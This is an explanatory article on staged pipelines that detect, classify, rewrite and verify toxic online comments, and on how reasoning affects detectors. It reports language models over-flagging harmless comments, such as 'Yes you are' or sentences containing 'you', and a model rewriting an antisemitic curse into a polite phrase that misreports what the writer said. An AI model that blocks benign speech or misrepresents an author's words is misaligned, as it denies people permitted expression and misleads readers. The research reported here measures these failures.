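# Staged pipelines for detecting, typing, rewriting and checking toxic text, and what reasoning models add to them

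## What a staged detoxification pipeline is

Text detoxification means rewriting a toxic message to remove the toxicity but keep the meaning. For example, a system might rewrite "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" as "Do you realize that's wrong?", which still tells the other person that they are mistaken. A single model can do this in one step, but a staged pipeline divides the work among four components: a detector decides whether the text is toxic, a type predictor identifies the kind of toxicity, a rewriter produces the non-toxic version, and a verifier accepts the rewrite, rejects it or sends it back. Each component can be a small classifier, a language model that answers directly, or a language model that writes out its reasoning first. The last option takes the most computation, and whether the benefit justifies it has to be judged separately for each stage.

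### Why a platform might rewrite

The usual moderation tools act on whole posts. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025), in *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, list removal, downranking, keyword muting and unfollowing, and argue that none can separate one hurtful element from the useful content around it.

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) measured that loss in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*. They converted 5 million US political tweets into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They then removed every tweet that scored above 0.8 on the Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity scorer. This removed only 3% of the tweets but shifted the overall distribution of meanings about as much as deleting 4 of the data's 67 topics at random. Removing the same number of tweets at random did not shift it. Racism and the Black Lives Matter movement were among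 the topics with the heaviest losses, because people often discuss them in angry language.

The same researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rephrase the tweets that scored above 0.5. Average toxicity fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the distribution shifted less than it did under removal. The advantage was smallest for the most toxic tweets, many of which contain only an insult. Habibi and colleagues also note that rephrasing requires computing power and monitoring of the output, and that users may find a rewritten post intrusive or manipulative. They do not recommend rephrasing direct threats or defamation.

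Hiding offensive messages also does little to change their authors' behavior. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomized trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, filtering cut views of offensive posts by 95% but did not significantly change how much people visited, read or wrote, or how much offensive material they produced. The paper contrasts this with an earlier trial on Twitter, in which users prompted to reconsider an offensive reply were less likely to send it and later tweeted less offensive material. The prompt did not offer a rewrite, so the Twitter trial is better evidence for intervening before publication than for machine-written alternatives.

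In *Neighbors can use generative AI for a kinder and more engaging community* (2023), Nextdoor announced a writing assistant that suggests a kinder version of any comment that sets off its existing "Kindness Reminder". Users of the Chinese network Weibo asked for something similar in the survey behind *DeMod* (2024): an explanation of which words are the problem, a suggested revision in their own style, and the final decision on the text. An author who has to approve the rewrite can catch mistakes the verifier misses, but a platform that rewrites posts without the author's approval lacks this check.

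### What counts as toxic, and what counts as reasoning

Definitions of toxicity differ, and the differences determine what a pipeline can do. The Perspective API's definition covers comments that are rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) describes a range from overt slurs, insults and profanity to subtler microaggressions, sarcasm and condescension. Implicit toxicity falls at the subtle end and is hostility conveyed through insinuation, irony or context, without abusive words.

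Research on rewriting has mostly dealt with overt toxicity. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), the task page of a competition that supplies much of the evidence on rewriting, limits the task to obscene or rude wording around some neutral content. The reason, according to Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko's *MultiParaDetox* (2024), is that a rude sentence with a harmless message can lose its rudeness and keep its message, whereas an implicitly toxic sentence often has a toxic message that a faithful paraphrase would preserve.

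If a text's whole message is abuse, no non-toxic version can keep its meaning, and the text is called non-detoxifiable. Such texts can be explicit, like "Are you that dumb you can't figure it out?", which contains only an insult. They are also common. For TextDetox 2025, a native speaker went through 3,488 possibly toxic sentences from a Japanese forum. Only 600 yielded a rewrite, and most of the rest failed because the entire text was toxic. A model told to rewrite such a text will usually produce something anyway. The writer of one tweet in Habibi and colleagues' sample thanked the Auschwitz museum and then cursed Jews. GPT-4o-mini replaced the curse with "I have strong feelings about this topic," which is polite but misreports what the writer wrote.

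A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate thinking before it answers. Tests of detoxification repeatedly use DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's o3-mini, which both date from January 2025 and are now well behind the best models. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no special training, because the user simply asks a language model in the prompt to work in written steps. Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* that the Hebrew part of their data began with a chain-of-thought prompt, which guided a model to identify the toxic elements of a comment and then write a neutral version. Human annotators corrected the results.

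The two can also occur together. One team in the competition gave a chain-of-thought prompt to DeepSeek-R1, so its score doesn't show whether the prompt or the training produced the result. Similar confounds occur throughout the literature.

### The ParaDetox procedure

The division into stages predates the systems that now use it and comes from a way of organising paid human work. In 2022 there was no parallel corpus for detoxification, meaning a dataset of toxic sentences paired with non-toxic rewrites for a model to learn from. In *ParaDetox*, Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues (2022) set out to build one in English without hiring experts, so they needed a way for untrained workers to check one another's work.

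They drew 7,000 sentences from each of three collections of online comments, keeping only those that an automatic classifier rated toxic with a confidence above 0.8. Three tasks followed on a crowdsourcing platform:

1. A worker rewrote the sentence so that it no longer sounded offensive and still meant the same, or pressed a button marked "I can't rewrite the text" and could give a reason.
2. Other workers saw the original beside the rewrite and judged whether the two meant the same.
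3. Rewrites that passed went to workers who saw only the new sentence and judged whether it contained offence or swearing.

Three to five people labelled each item in the two checking tasks, and Logacheva and colleagues kept only labels whose estimated confidence exceeded 90%. Workers earned money for a rewrite only if it passed both checks. An "I can't rewrite" button meant they didn't have to invent rewrites for sentences that have none, but they earned money for using it only if another worker had said the same about that sentence. Otherwise, a worker could have refused every sentence and still collected the fee.

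Workers produced at least one approved rewrite for 12,610 of the 21,000 sentences, and 20,437 rewrites in total, at a cost of $811.55. They made 1.36 changes per sentence on average, so most rewrites stay very close to the original. Some workers overcorrected by replacing neutral words such as "dead" with euphemisms, as though any unpleasant subject were offensive. A model trained on these pairs may learn to do the same.

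ParaDetox already has most stages of the later pipeline. Its first task does the rewriter's job, its second and third do the verifier's, and the classifier that selected the sentences is a detector. It has no type predictor because the workers could see what was wrong with a sentence.

### One sentence through four stages

Later systems used models to do the workers' jobs and added detection and typing before those steps. Each system does this slightly differently, and some merge or skip stages. The example from the opening, which Logacheva and colleagues used in their instructions to workers, shows the general scheme. Its scores are invented for illustration.

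The detector receives only the message, "You realize that's stupid, don't you?" It returns a toxicity score, say 0.78, and the platform compares this with a threshold it has chosen. (Grüning and Katsaros used 0.70 in their second trial.) A message that scores below the threshold leaves the pipeline unchanged. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026), which describes a small system for two African languages, likewise defines the task so that the output equals the input for any sentence labelled non-toxic. Our message scores above the threshold, so it goes to the next stage.

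The type predictor receives the same text, now flagged as toxic, and adds a description. Here that might be "insult, mild, aimed at an idea, located in the word *stupid*". Other messages would be labelled "threat", "identity attack" or "profanity", and a platform may want to send threats to a human moderator and never to the rewriter. Systems differ in how much they pass on. *AEGIS* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a single trained model to mark the harmful stretches of text, grade each as lower or higher in intensity, and predict which protected groups the message mentions. The model also discards any stretch shorter than two tokens (words or pieces of words) as probably noise, so it could miss a lone "stupid".

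The rewriter takes the original message and this description and produces one or more candidate rewrites. The description affects which edit is suitable. If the label were "profanity used for emphasis", deleting the word would probably be enough. But deleting "stupid" from our sentence leaves "You realize that's, don't you?", so the rewriter needs a substitute that keeps the criticism. It proposes "Do you realize that's wrong?"

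The verifier needs both the original and the rewrite so that it can compare their meanings. It checks whether the rewrite is free of toxicity, means the same as the original, and reads naturally. Sameness of meaning can be harder to judge than it seems. Changing "stupid" to "wrong" in a comment about an idea, for example, removes the contempt and keeps only the disagreement, so a strict verifier might count it as losing part of the message. If the verifier accepts the rewrite, the pipeline sends it to the author or publishes it.

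Pipelines handle a rejected rewrite in different ways. *ylmmcl at Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025* (2025), a competition entry, runs the rewriter a second time if a classifier still gives the output a toxicity probability above 0.5. Park and colleagues allow up to three rounds of revision and test for lost meaning as well as remaining toxicity. *DetoxLLM* (2024) warns the user that the text may be non-detoxifiable when the rewrite does not match the original in meaning. This warning is the automated counterpart of the "I can't rewrite" button, and a pipeline without it will eventually produce a rewrite that misrepresents what the writer meant.

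The alternative to a staged pipeline is a single prompt. Dementieva, Babakov and Panchenko asked a language model to rewrite each text "in a more polite but natural form" while keeping its meaning, and used the output as is. This takes one call instead of four. It also can't carry an early mistake into later stages, since the model works from the full message throughout.

But a single prompt gives the platform only the finished text, with no threshold to adjust and no label to show the author. If a harmless message comes back altered, nobody can tell whether the model misjudged it as toxic or only tidied the prose. *AMEND* (Wang, 2026) also argues that a model that generates, evaluates and balances competing goals at once has no independent check on its work. Wang's system therefore uses separate critics for toxicity, meaning and fluency. The critics see the original and the candidate rewrite,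 but not which of several rewriters produced it.

Reasoning models blur this contrast. Given the single prompt, such a model may write that the sentence is an insult, that one word makes it offensive, that "wrong" could replace that word, and that the result still makes the point. It has then gone through something like the four stages in one answer, but without outside checks or intermediate results that the platform can rely on. Reasoning can therefore help by improving a stage or by making stages unnecessary, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

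### The joint score

Most comparisons of detoxification systems use a joint score, J. For each text, an automatic scorer gives the rewrite three marks between 0 and 1: non-toxicity (N), similarity of content (S) and fluency (F). J is the average over all n texts of the product of the three:

J = (1/n) × Σ (Nᵢ × Sᵢ × Fᵢ)

If our rewrite scores 0.95 for non-toxicity, 0.85 for similarity and 0.85 for fluency, the product of these scores is 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.69. A system with a J of 0.7 can therefore look mediocre even when it does fairly well on all three measures.

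The three scores are multiplied because each part of the task is easy if a system neglects the others. Copying the input preserves its meaning perfectly, and answering every input with "Have a nice day" is fluent and harmless. In a weighted sum, high scores on two parts can make up for a failure on the third, but in a product, a score near zero pulls the whole result towards zero.

Russian results from *MultiParaDetox* show how a weighted sum can hide a loss of meaning. With the single prompt described above, the language model LLaMa scored 0.896 for non-toxicity, 0.285 for similarity and 0.763 for fluency; it removed most of the message along with the abuse. A smaller model trained on Russian pairs scored 0.772, 0.750 and 0.781. Wang ranks candidates using weights of 0.55 for non-toxicity, 0.30 for meaning and 0.15 for fluency. With these weights, LLaMa gets 0.69 and the trained model 0.77,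 a much smaller gap than the one between their J scores of 0.195 and 0.492. To guard against this, Wang applies the weights only after discarding every candidate that scores below 0.72 on meaning or 0.70 on fluency.

Multiplying the scores for each text before averaging also matters, because averaging first can give credit to a system that has produced no usable rewrites. Suppose a system returns two fluent texts, one clean but meaningless and the other faithful but still abusive. Its average scores are 0.5 for non-toxicity, 0.5 for faithfulness and 1 for fluency, and their product is 0.25. Multiplying first gives each text a score of 0, so the average is correctly 0.

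### TextDetox 2025

TextDetox 2025 was a shared task, a competition in which every team runs its system on the same test data. It covered 15 languages, with 600 toxic test sentences in each. For nine of them (English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic), the organisers supplied 400 training pairs per language, on top of larger existing corpora for English and Russian. For the other six (Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media), they supplied no pairs, so teams had to carry over what their systems had learned elsewhere. Human rewrites in all 15 languages serve as references. The organisers received 26 submissions in the test phase and reported average scores separately for the two groups of languages.

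On the nine languages with training pairs, Dementieva and colleagues report an automatic J of 0.854 for the human rewrites and 0.475 for copying the input unchanged, which is more than half the human score. J is the product of non-toxicity, similarity and fluency. Similarity and fluency cannot exceed 1, so the unchanged toxic sentences must have averaged at least 0.475 for non-toxicity. The useful range runs from about 0.48 to 0.85, so a lead of 0.02 covers around a twentieth of it.

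The range also varies by language. In English, copying the input scores 0.353 and the human rewrites score 0.822. In Amharic the scores are 0.461 and 0.742, which leaves much less room to distinguish a good system from one that copies its input. Across the six languages without training pairs, the averages are 0.482 and 0.847. These scores can't be compared with those in ParaDetox, where copying scored 0.02 and human rewrites 0.66, because the organisers have since replaced the models that compute the three marks and added the human references to the calculation.

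The competition tests only part of a pipeline. Every sentence in it is toxic, and the organisers chose sentences that people could rewrite. A team could win without a detector or a type predictor, and the competition does not test whether a system leaves harmless messages alone. On a real platform most messages are harmless, so the detector first has to find the toxic ones.

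## Deciding whether a text is toxic, with and without reasoning

A detector flags every text that scores above a threshold the platform sets. A lower threshold catches more toxic texts but also flags more harmless ones.

### False positives and recall

The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, and recall is the share of toxic texts it flags. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports counts for a classifier on 4,000 texts from Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments on news sites. The classifier flagged 118 of the 3,684 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 3.2%, and 196 of the 316 toxic ones, a recall of 62%.

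Its accuracy, the share of all comments it classified correctly, was 94%. But a detector that flagged nothing would have reached 92% on the same comments, because only 8% of them were toxic. Many evaluations report F1 instead, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged texts that are toxic. F1 runs from 0 to 1, and a detector that flags nothing scores 0. Like accuracy, though, F1 describes the detector at a single threshold, which may not be the one a platform would choose.

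Evaluators can also compare detectors by their recall at a 1% false positive rate. They raise the threshold until at most 1% of harmless texts score above it, then measure the share of toxic texts that still do. This measure suits a platform where nearly everything is harmless, and it can rank two detectors in the opposite order from accuracy.

### Classifiers and prompted language models

Most detectors are either fine-tuned classifiers or prompted language models. A fine-tuned classifier is a fairly small language model trained further on labelled comments to output a probability of toxicity. It reads the text once, without generating any text. A prompted language model needs no such training. The prompt contains a definition of toxicity and the comment, and the model answers "toxic" or "not toxic". To get a score, the operator can read the probability the model assigns to "toxic" as its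 next word, or ask it for a rating from 0 to 100.

Many users of toxicity classifiers now have to look for a replacement, because the Perspective API stopped admitting new users in February 2026 and closes at the end of the year (Yue and Vance, 2026, *"You" Is Not Toxic*). Yue and Vance expect researchers to measure toxicity with large language models from now on.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) compares prompted language models with fine-tuned classifiers on a dataset of Reddit comments in six languages. Three annotators judged each of just under 3,000 test comments with the preceding thread in view. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without reasoning first, reached an F1 of 0.77 for toxicity without being given any examples. XLM-RoBERTa, a much smaller classifier, reached 0.67 after fine-tuning. Random guessing in proportion to how common each label is would give 0.50.

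The test favours GPT-4o in two ways. The classifier was trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it learned to reproduce the judgments of the model it was compared with. GPT-4o also selected the threads, so the annotators never saw threads whose toxicity it had missed. The annotators agreed only moderately about what was toxic (a kappa of 0.42 on average, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so no detector could agree with all of them.

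Prompted models also tend to flag too many texts. In Yue and Vance's sample of Civil Comments, crowd workers called 7.6% of the comments toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 22% and 27%, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, flagged 57%. If a model gives each comment a toxicity score, an operator can raise the threshold until the model flags about as many comments as people do. This works only if toxic texts score higher than harmless ones, and reasoning changes the scores.

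### The same models with reasoning on and off

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple, ran the same models with and without reasoning and compared their scores. They tested three groups (the numbers in the names give the size in billions of parameters):

- five standard language models with no extra training: Llama-3-1B, Llama-3-8B, and Qwen2.5 in sizes 7B, 14B and 32B;
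- three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think, and a 32B version of Qwen that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1;
- a Llama-3-8B that they fine-tuned on GuardReasoner, a collection of about 128,000 safety examples, each with written reasoning and a verdict.

The models labeled texts from nine benchmarks as safe or unsafe. Four contain prompts that users send to chatbots: ToxicChat, OpenAI Moderation, AegisSafetyTest and the prompt half of WildGuardTest. The other five contain chatbot responses: HarmBench, SafeRLHF, BeaverTails, XSTest and the response half of WildGuardTest.

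The researchers switched reasoning on and off differently for standard and reasoning models. They prompted the standard models to give either a reasoning section followed by a verdict or the verdict alone. The reasoning models reason by default, so to turn it off, the researchers placed an empty thinking block at the start of the answer, and the model continued as if the reasoning were finished.

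To get a score, the researchers wrote the beginning of the model's answer themselves, stopping just before the verdict. They then took the model's probabilities for "Safe" and "Unsafe" as the next word and rescaled them to sum to 1. With reasoning on, the model first wrote its reasoning, and the researchers added the same unfinished answer after it. Both modes therefore yield the same kind of score, and any difference comes from the reasoning.

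The table gives averages over the nine benchmarks, weighted by size, in per cent.

| Model | Accuracy, reasoning on | Accuracy, reasoning off | Recall at 1% false positives, on | Recall at 1% false positives, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 80.6 | 76.9 | 13.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama-3-1B | 65.8 | 54.5 | 3.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.7 | 80.0 | 29.5 | 31.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 78.6 | 21.7 | 33.5 |
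| Qwen2.5-14B | 81.9 | 79.4 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 81.8 | 80.5 | 24.1 | 36.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6 | 80.4 | 8.1 | 31.7 |
| K2-Think | 82.4 | 81.7 | 16.1 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 80.2 | 81.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |

Reasoning raised accuracy in seven of the nine models, though by less than one percentage point in three of them, and lowered it in the other two. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell in all nine. The contrast is sharpest in the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, whose accuracy rose by almost four points while its recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%. The gap in recall narrows as more false positives are allowed. At a 5% rate, the same model caught 46.0% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 62.6% without.

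Even the gain in accuracy may depend partly on the threshold, which Chegini and colleagues fixed at 0.5. On OpenAI Moderation, the fine-tuned model's accuracy was 81.4% with reasoning and 66.6% without. But a randomly chosen unsafe text from this benchmark scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 95.0% of the time without reasoning and 92.1% of the time with it. The scores without reasoning separated the two groups better, but 0.5 was not the right place to divide them. Averaged over all nine benchmarks, the unsafe text scored higher 88.4% of the time without reasoning and 85.5% with it. A platform that tunes its own threshold could therefore probably get much of the extra accuracy without reasoning.

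### Why reasoning makes errors look certain

Without reasoning, the fine-tuned Llama scored many texts between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes often fell in that range. With reasoning, it scored almost every text close to 0 or 1, including those it got wrong. Chegini and colleagues traced this shift by cutting the reasoning off after each token and reading the score at that point. For one harmless ToxicChat prompt, the probability of "Unsafe" rose from 9% at the start of the reasoning to 99% at the end. The average over many false positives rose in the same way.

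Suppose a platform allows at most 10 of 1,000 harmless texts to be flagged. If reasoning gives 30 of them a score above 0.99, the threshold must also be above 0.99, and the detector misses every toxic text that scores 0.98. If those 30 harmless texts had scored 0.6 instead, a threshold of 0.7 would have flagged none of them and still caught the toxic texts at 0.98. Reasoning can therefore correct many mistakes and still make a detector worse when few false alarms are allowed, because the harmless texts it still gets wrong score near the top of the scale.

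Asking the model how sure it is did not avoid this problem when Chegini and colleagues tested QwQ-32B. Their prompt asked for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. With the stated confidence, reasoning raised recall at 1% false positives from 10.0% to 15.5%. But the word probabilities under the same prompt gave 30.6% without reasoning and 16.8% with it, so the best result still came from the direct answer. On several benchmarks, recall from the stated confidence was zero at this limit. The researchers suspect that the model states too few distinct values for the threshold to be set finely.

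A better remedy is to run both modes and average their scores. If only one of the two is confidently wrong about a text, the average lands nearer the middle, where a threshold can deal with it. The most impressive result comes from a different task, which was to spot answers that a source document does not support. On one such benchmark, QwQ-32B caught 26.6% of the bad answers without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the average, all at 1% false positives. (This is also a case where reasoning by itself helped at a strict limit.)

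On the safety benchmarks, Chegini and colleagues report averaging only for the five standard models, and it helps less there. With averaging, Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better than in either mode alone, with an accuracy of 79.2% and a recall of 34.3%. Qwen2.5-32B reached its best accuracy, 82.2%, but its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging mostly gives an operator the accuracy of reasoning while keeping most of the recall of direct answers, but it requires running the model in both modes.

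When the prompt told QwQ-32B to answer "Unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its recall on ToxicChat with reasoning rose from 21.5% to 40.1%, but direct answers remained better overall.

### What the difference would mean on a platform

None of the nine benchmarks consists of social media comments. Their "unsafe" label covers requests for dangerous instructions as well as abuse, and a detector of rude comments may behave differently. But suppose the fine-tuned Llama's rates did carry over to a platform with 100,000 comments, of which 2% are toxic, making 2,000 toxic comments and 98,000 harmless ones.

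At a 1% false positive rate, the detector flags 980 harmless comments with or without reasoning. It also catches 800 toxic comments without reasoning, compared with 276 with reasoning. As a result, 45% of the comments it passes to the next stage are toxic without reasoning, and 22% are toxic with it.

The platform could instead keep reasoning on and leave the threshold at 0.5. At that setting, the model's recall was 76.9% and its false positive rate was 15.3%. It would catch 1,538 toxic comments and flag about 15,000 harmless ones, which would also move on towards the rewriter. A platform might accept this if it only suggests rewrites to authors, but not if it replaces their posts without asking.

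Some tests are closer to the problem a platform faces. In *GMP*, Dong, She and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from public moderation datasets, merging some of the texts so that a single comment breaks several rules. Two Chinese models, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, both did worse with thinking on than with it off. DeepSeek's macro F1, an average in which rare categories count as much as common ones, fell from 0.57 to 0.47 with thinking on.

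This result is less favourable to reasoning than Apple's, since even the ordinary score fell, but it needs some caution. DeepSeek-V3.1 was one of three models that supplied the benchmark's labels, and human experts settled only the cases where all three disagreed, so its score partly measures agreement with itself. The score also depends on naming each violation, which is more than a detector has to do. In the related field of detecting attacks on chatbots, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) likewise found no model whose F1 improved in thinking mode.

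### Toxicity without toxic words

Reasoning ought to help most with comments whose meaning readers have to infer, and detectors do miss such comments. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI on Reddit, a detector missed 24 of the 112 posts that people had marked as toxic. Ten of the 24 used sarcasm or mild derision, and nine expressed contempt for AI-generated content, often with the word "slop". The classifier in *Beyond Accuracy* also missed toxic comments that were indirect, rhetorical or dependent on context.

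However, detecting implicit hostility does not always require inference. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides implicit hate speech into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds. The meaning of the shallow kind has become widely known, and simple classifiers can learn to recognise it. The paper argues that detection suffers when systems treat the targeted and context-dependent kinds alike.

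*SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) is a test for hostility that takes the form of an argument. The method extracts the conclusion of an openly hateful comment, for example that a certain group should be expelled. A language model then writes two statements that would lead a reader to that conclusion. The first is a widely shared belief, such as "Groups that increase crime harm the community." The second is a claim that this group increases crime in the town. The text contains only these two statements, leaving the reader to infer that the group harms the community and then that it should be expelled.

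From each of 4,745 such texts, Su and colleagues made two harder versions. One replaces the name of the group with a coded reference. The other turns the argument into a casual post full of disclaimers and insinuation. Across twelve detectors, the average share of texts recognised as hateful fell at every step:

- 76.8% of the original hateful comments;
- 43.5% of the arguments;
- 32.9% of the versions with a coded reference;
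- 21.2% of the insinuating posts.

Three fine-tuned classifiers almost failed on the last group, with an average of 6.8%. The open language models managed 26.5%.

Part of this drop comes from how Su and colleagues built the test. They kept an original comment only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it, and several of those detectors were among the twelve they later tested. The softened texts had to pass a safety filter. Human judges also found a hostile message in only 64% of the insinuating posts they checked, so even a perfect detector would not flag all of them. The finding that detectors do worse on veiled hostility is reasonably secure, but 21.2% probably understates their performance.

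GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model that often reasons before it gives its label, recognised 10.7% of the insinuating posts, while Gemma3-4B, a Google model a fifth of its size, recognised 42.0%. Su and colleagues conclude that generic chain-of-thought reasoning is not enough for this kind of hostility. But the two models were also trained differently, and GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI also trained to reason, had the best result at 49.8%.

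The main test contains no harmless texts either, so a model that called everything hateful would score 100%. In a smaller test that added matched texts with friendly conclusions, GPT-5 mini was right 72.6% of the time and GPT-OSS 55.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Human judges agreed with the intended labels in 85.7% of cases on a balanced sample of the same kind.

In a further experiment that bears more directly on what reasoning could contribute, Su and colleagues gave three models the hidden premise along with the text. Qwen3-4B recognised 23.0% of the insinuating posts without the premise and 92.4% with it. They infer that models can recognise hostility but miss it in these posts because they do not work out the hidden premise themselves.

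That is a good argument for some kind of reasoning, but it falls far short of showing that a model's own reasoning would be enough. The premise is a plain accusation against a group, so the task is easy once the premise is written out. A model reasoning on its own would still have to find the premise unaided. The experiment also doesn't show how often a model looking for hidden premises would find one in a harmless comment.

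ToxiREX gives some idea of how often a model finds a toxic comment's implication by itself. Its annotators recorded what each toxic comment implies, about whom, and with what attitude. Schouten and colleagues examined 47 English comments in which the annotators agreed that there was a toxic implication. GPT-4o's account matched at least one annotator's in 23 cases, 13 of them with small differences. In 10 cases it described something else, and in 14 it found no implication. Some of the mismatches came from the complicated form the model had to fill in, since its free-text description was often closer to the annotators' reading. The form is a less convincing explanation for the 14 cases where the model found nothing. Those cases would be a natural place to try a reasoning model, but the study's baselines are GPT-4o and fine-tuned classifiers, so it doesn't show whether reasoning would help.

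A written explanation is also weak evidence that the model has understood the comment. In *HateXScore*, Hu and Lee (2026) had seven models judge possible hate speech and give reasons, then masked the words each model had quoted and checked whether its probability changed. Even on explicit hate, almost every model stated a clear verdict, but only some quoted words that substantially affected that verdict. A model may also decide before it writes out its reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) could usually predict, before a reasoning model had written any visible thinking, whether it would refuse a request.

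### Harmless comments that detectors flag

*Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether swear words, which are often blamed for over-flagging, explain why models flag comments that human raters had judged benign. GPT-4o flagged a larger share of the benign comments with offensive terms than of those without. Yet about half of its false positives contained no offensive terms, because most benign comments have none. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, flagged the comment "Yes you are." Among the eleven models in the study, all older, larger versions tended to over-flag less than smaller ones of the same kind.

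Short comments give little context, and a model may imagine a hostile one. Wang and colleagues asked models to imagine who would write a given comment and in what situation. The imagined scenes leaned more towards debate, conspiracy and politics for comments a model had wrongly flagged than for comments it had correctly passed. The researchers don't treat these scenes as a record of how the model reached its verdict, but they also found that putting a topic cue before a comment changed how often models flagged it. Asking a detector to reason about implications therefore risks having it supply the wrong context.

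Yue and Vance found in 1.25 million news comments that language models mistake the word "you" for a sign of toxicity. Claude Haiku flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments with no "you" in them and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater, compared with the other raters, wrongly flagged 6% and 10% of the same two groups. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

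Raising the threshold does not remove this bias. When Yue and Vance made seven language models flag only as many comments as the crowd did, each still flagged harmless comments with four or more such words at least 3.3 times as often as those with none. This is a problem for a detoxification pipeline, which is largely meant for people arguing with one another. Replies deep in a thread address someone more often, so Haiku's labels show toxicity rising with every level of reply, while the crowd's labels show it falling slightly. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply answered made the false rise larger. More context therefore does not always help, even though implicit toxicity often depends on it.

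Reasoning can reduce over-flagging at a model's default threshold. In Apple's safety tests, Llama-3-8B without reasoning labelled 1,095 safe texts as unsafe. With reasoning, it labelled 705 of these correctly but wrongly flagged 63 other safe texts, leaving 453 false alarms. This would help an operator who has to use the model's yes-or-no answer unchanged. Reducing false alarms further would require raising the threshold, but many of the remaining false alarms would be hard to remove this way because reasoning has given them scores close to 1.

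## Predicting the type of toxicity

A type label is useful only if it changes what the rewriter does, or if the platform uses it to exclude some messages from rewriting.

### Form, target and explicitness

Taxonomies of toxicity usually divide it by form (what kind of abuse it is), by target (whom it attacks) or by how openly the writer expresses it. The streaming platform Twitch mixes the first two in its automatic moderation, which Fuchs, Rupp and colleagues (2026) use in *Toxicity in Twitch Chats*. It has four categories with eight subclasses:

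- harassment, which covers aggression and bullying;
- discrimination, which covers disability, sexuality or gender, misogyny, and race, ethnicity or religion;
- sexual content;
- profanity.

Aggression and profanity describe the form of a toxic text, while the subclasses of discrimination describe its target, so a racist threat belongs under both aggression and discrimination. In *From Triage to Impact*, Kalhor, Kamandloo and colleagues (2026) separate form from target in a benchmark of 1,200 Persian texts by labelling the group under attack, the aspect of identity that makes it a target, and the tactic. The six tactics are slurs, dehumanisation, stereotyping, incitement to violence, calls for exclusion and conspiracy theories, and a text can contain several.

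None of these categories specifies how to edit the text. The table pairs some common types with the edit each seems to need. The examples are human rewrites, some translated, from Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*.

| Type | Edit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity for emphasis | Delete it | "holy shit i thought that was a joke" → "I thought it was a joke!!" |
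| Insult added to a separate point | Delete the insult and keep the point | "You made a mistake you ass" → "You made a mistake" |
| Insult that contains a criticism | State the criticism plainly | "Old double standard dog" → "Someone who always views things with a double standard" |
| Contemptuous name for someone | Substitute a neutral name | "this asshole" → "this person" |
| Threat or curse | Remove the harm and keep the grievance, or send it to a moderator | "may God kill him" → "may God give him his judgment" |

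The last edit is the least faithful, because wishing for someone's death is different from wishing for a judgment on them. The target also matters. If a message uses a slur for an ethnic group and demands the group's expulsion, replacing the slur does not remove the demand.

Implicit toxicity contains no offending word for the rewriter to remove or replace. *ToxiFrench* (2025), which covers toxicity detection in French, lists twelve categories for analysing implicit toxicity, including coded language for insiders, hostility presented as concern, and prejudice presented as science. Two of the others, openly criticising a toxic idea and quoting one without endorsing it, are harmless. The rewriter should leave these unchanged, since cleaning up a quotation would misreport what the other person said.

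TextDetox 2025 handled implicit toxicity differently across languages. According to the organisers, Dementieva and colleagues, the Hebrew data kept only comments that a language model had labelled explicitly offensive. The Hinglish sentences came from posts labelled overtly or covertly aggressive.

Even when the label is correct, the right edit may be unclear. "Nobody gave a shit" contains profanity, but deleting the word leaves "nobody gave a". GPT-4 rewrote it as "nobody cared", which requires recognising that the swear word is part of an idiom. The type of edit also varies by language. When Dementieva, Babakov and their colleagues had GPT-4 summarise how people had made the rewrites, deletion accounted for 60% of the edits in Spanish and 14% in Chinese, where 84% were rephrasings. Some of this difference may come from the annotators' habits, since small teams wrote the Chinese rewrites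 and crowd workers wrote the Spanish ones.

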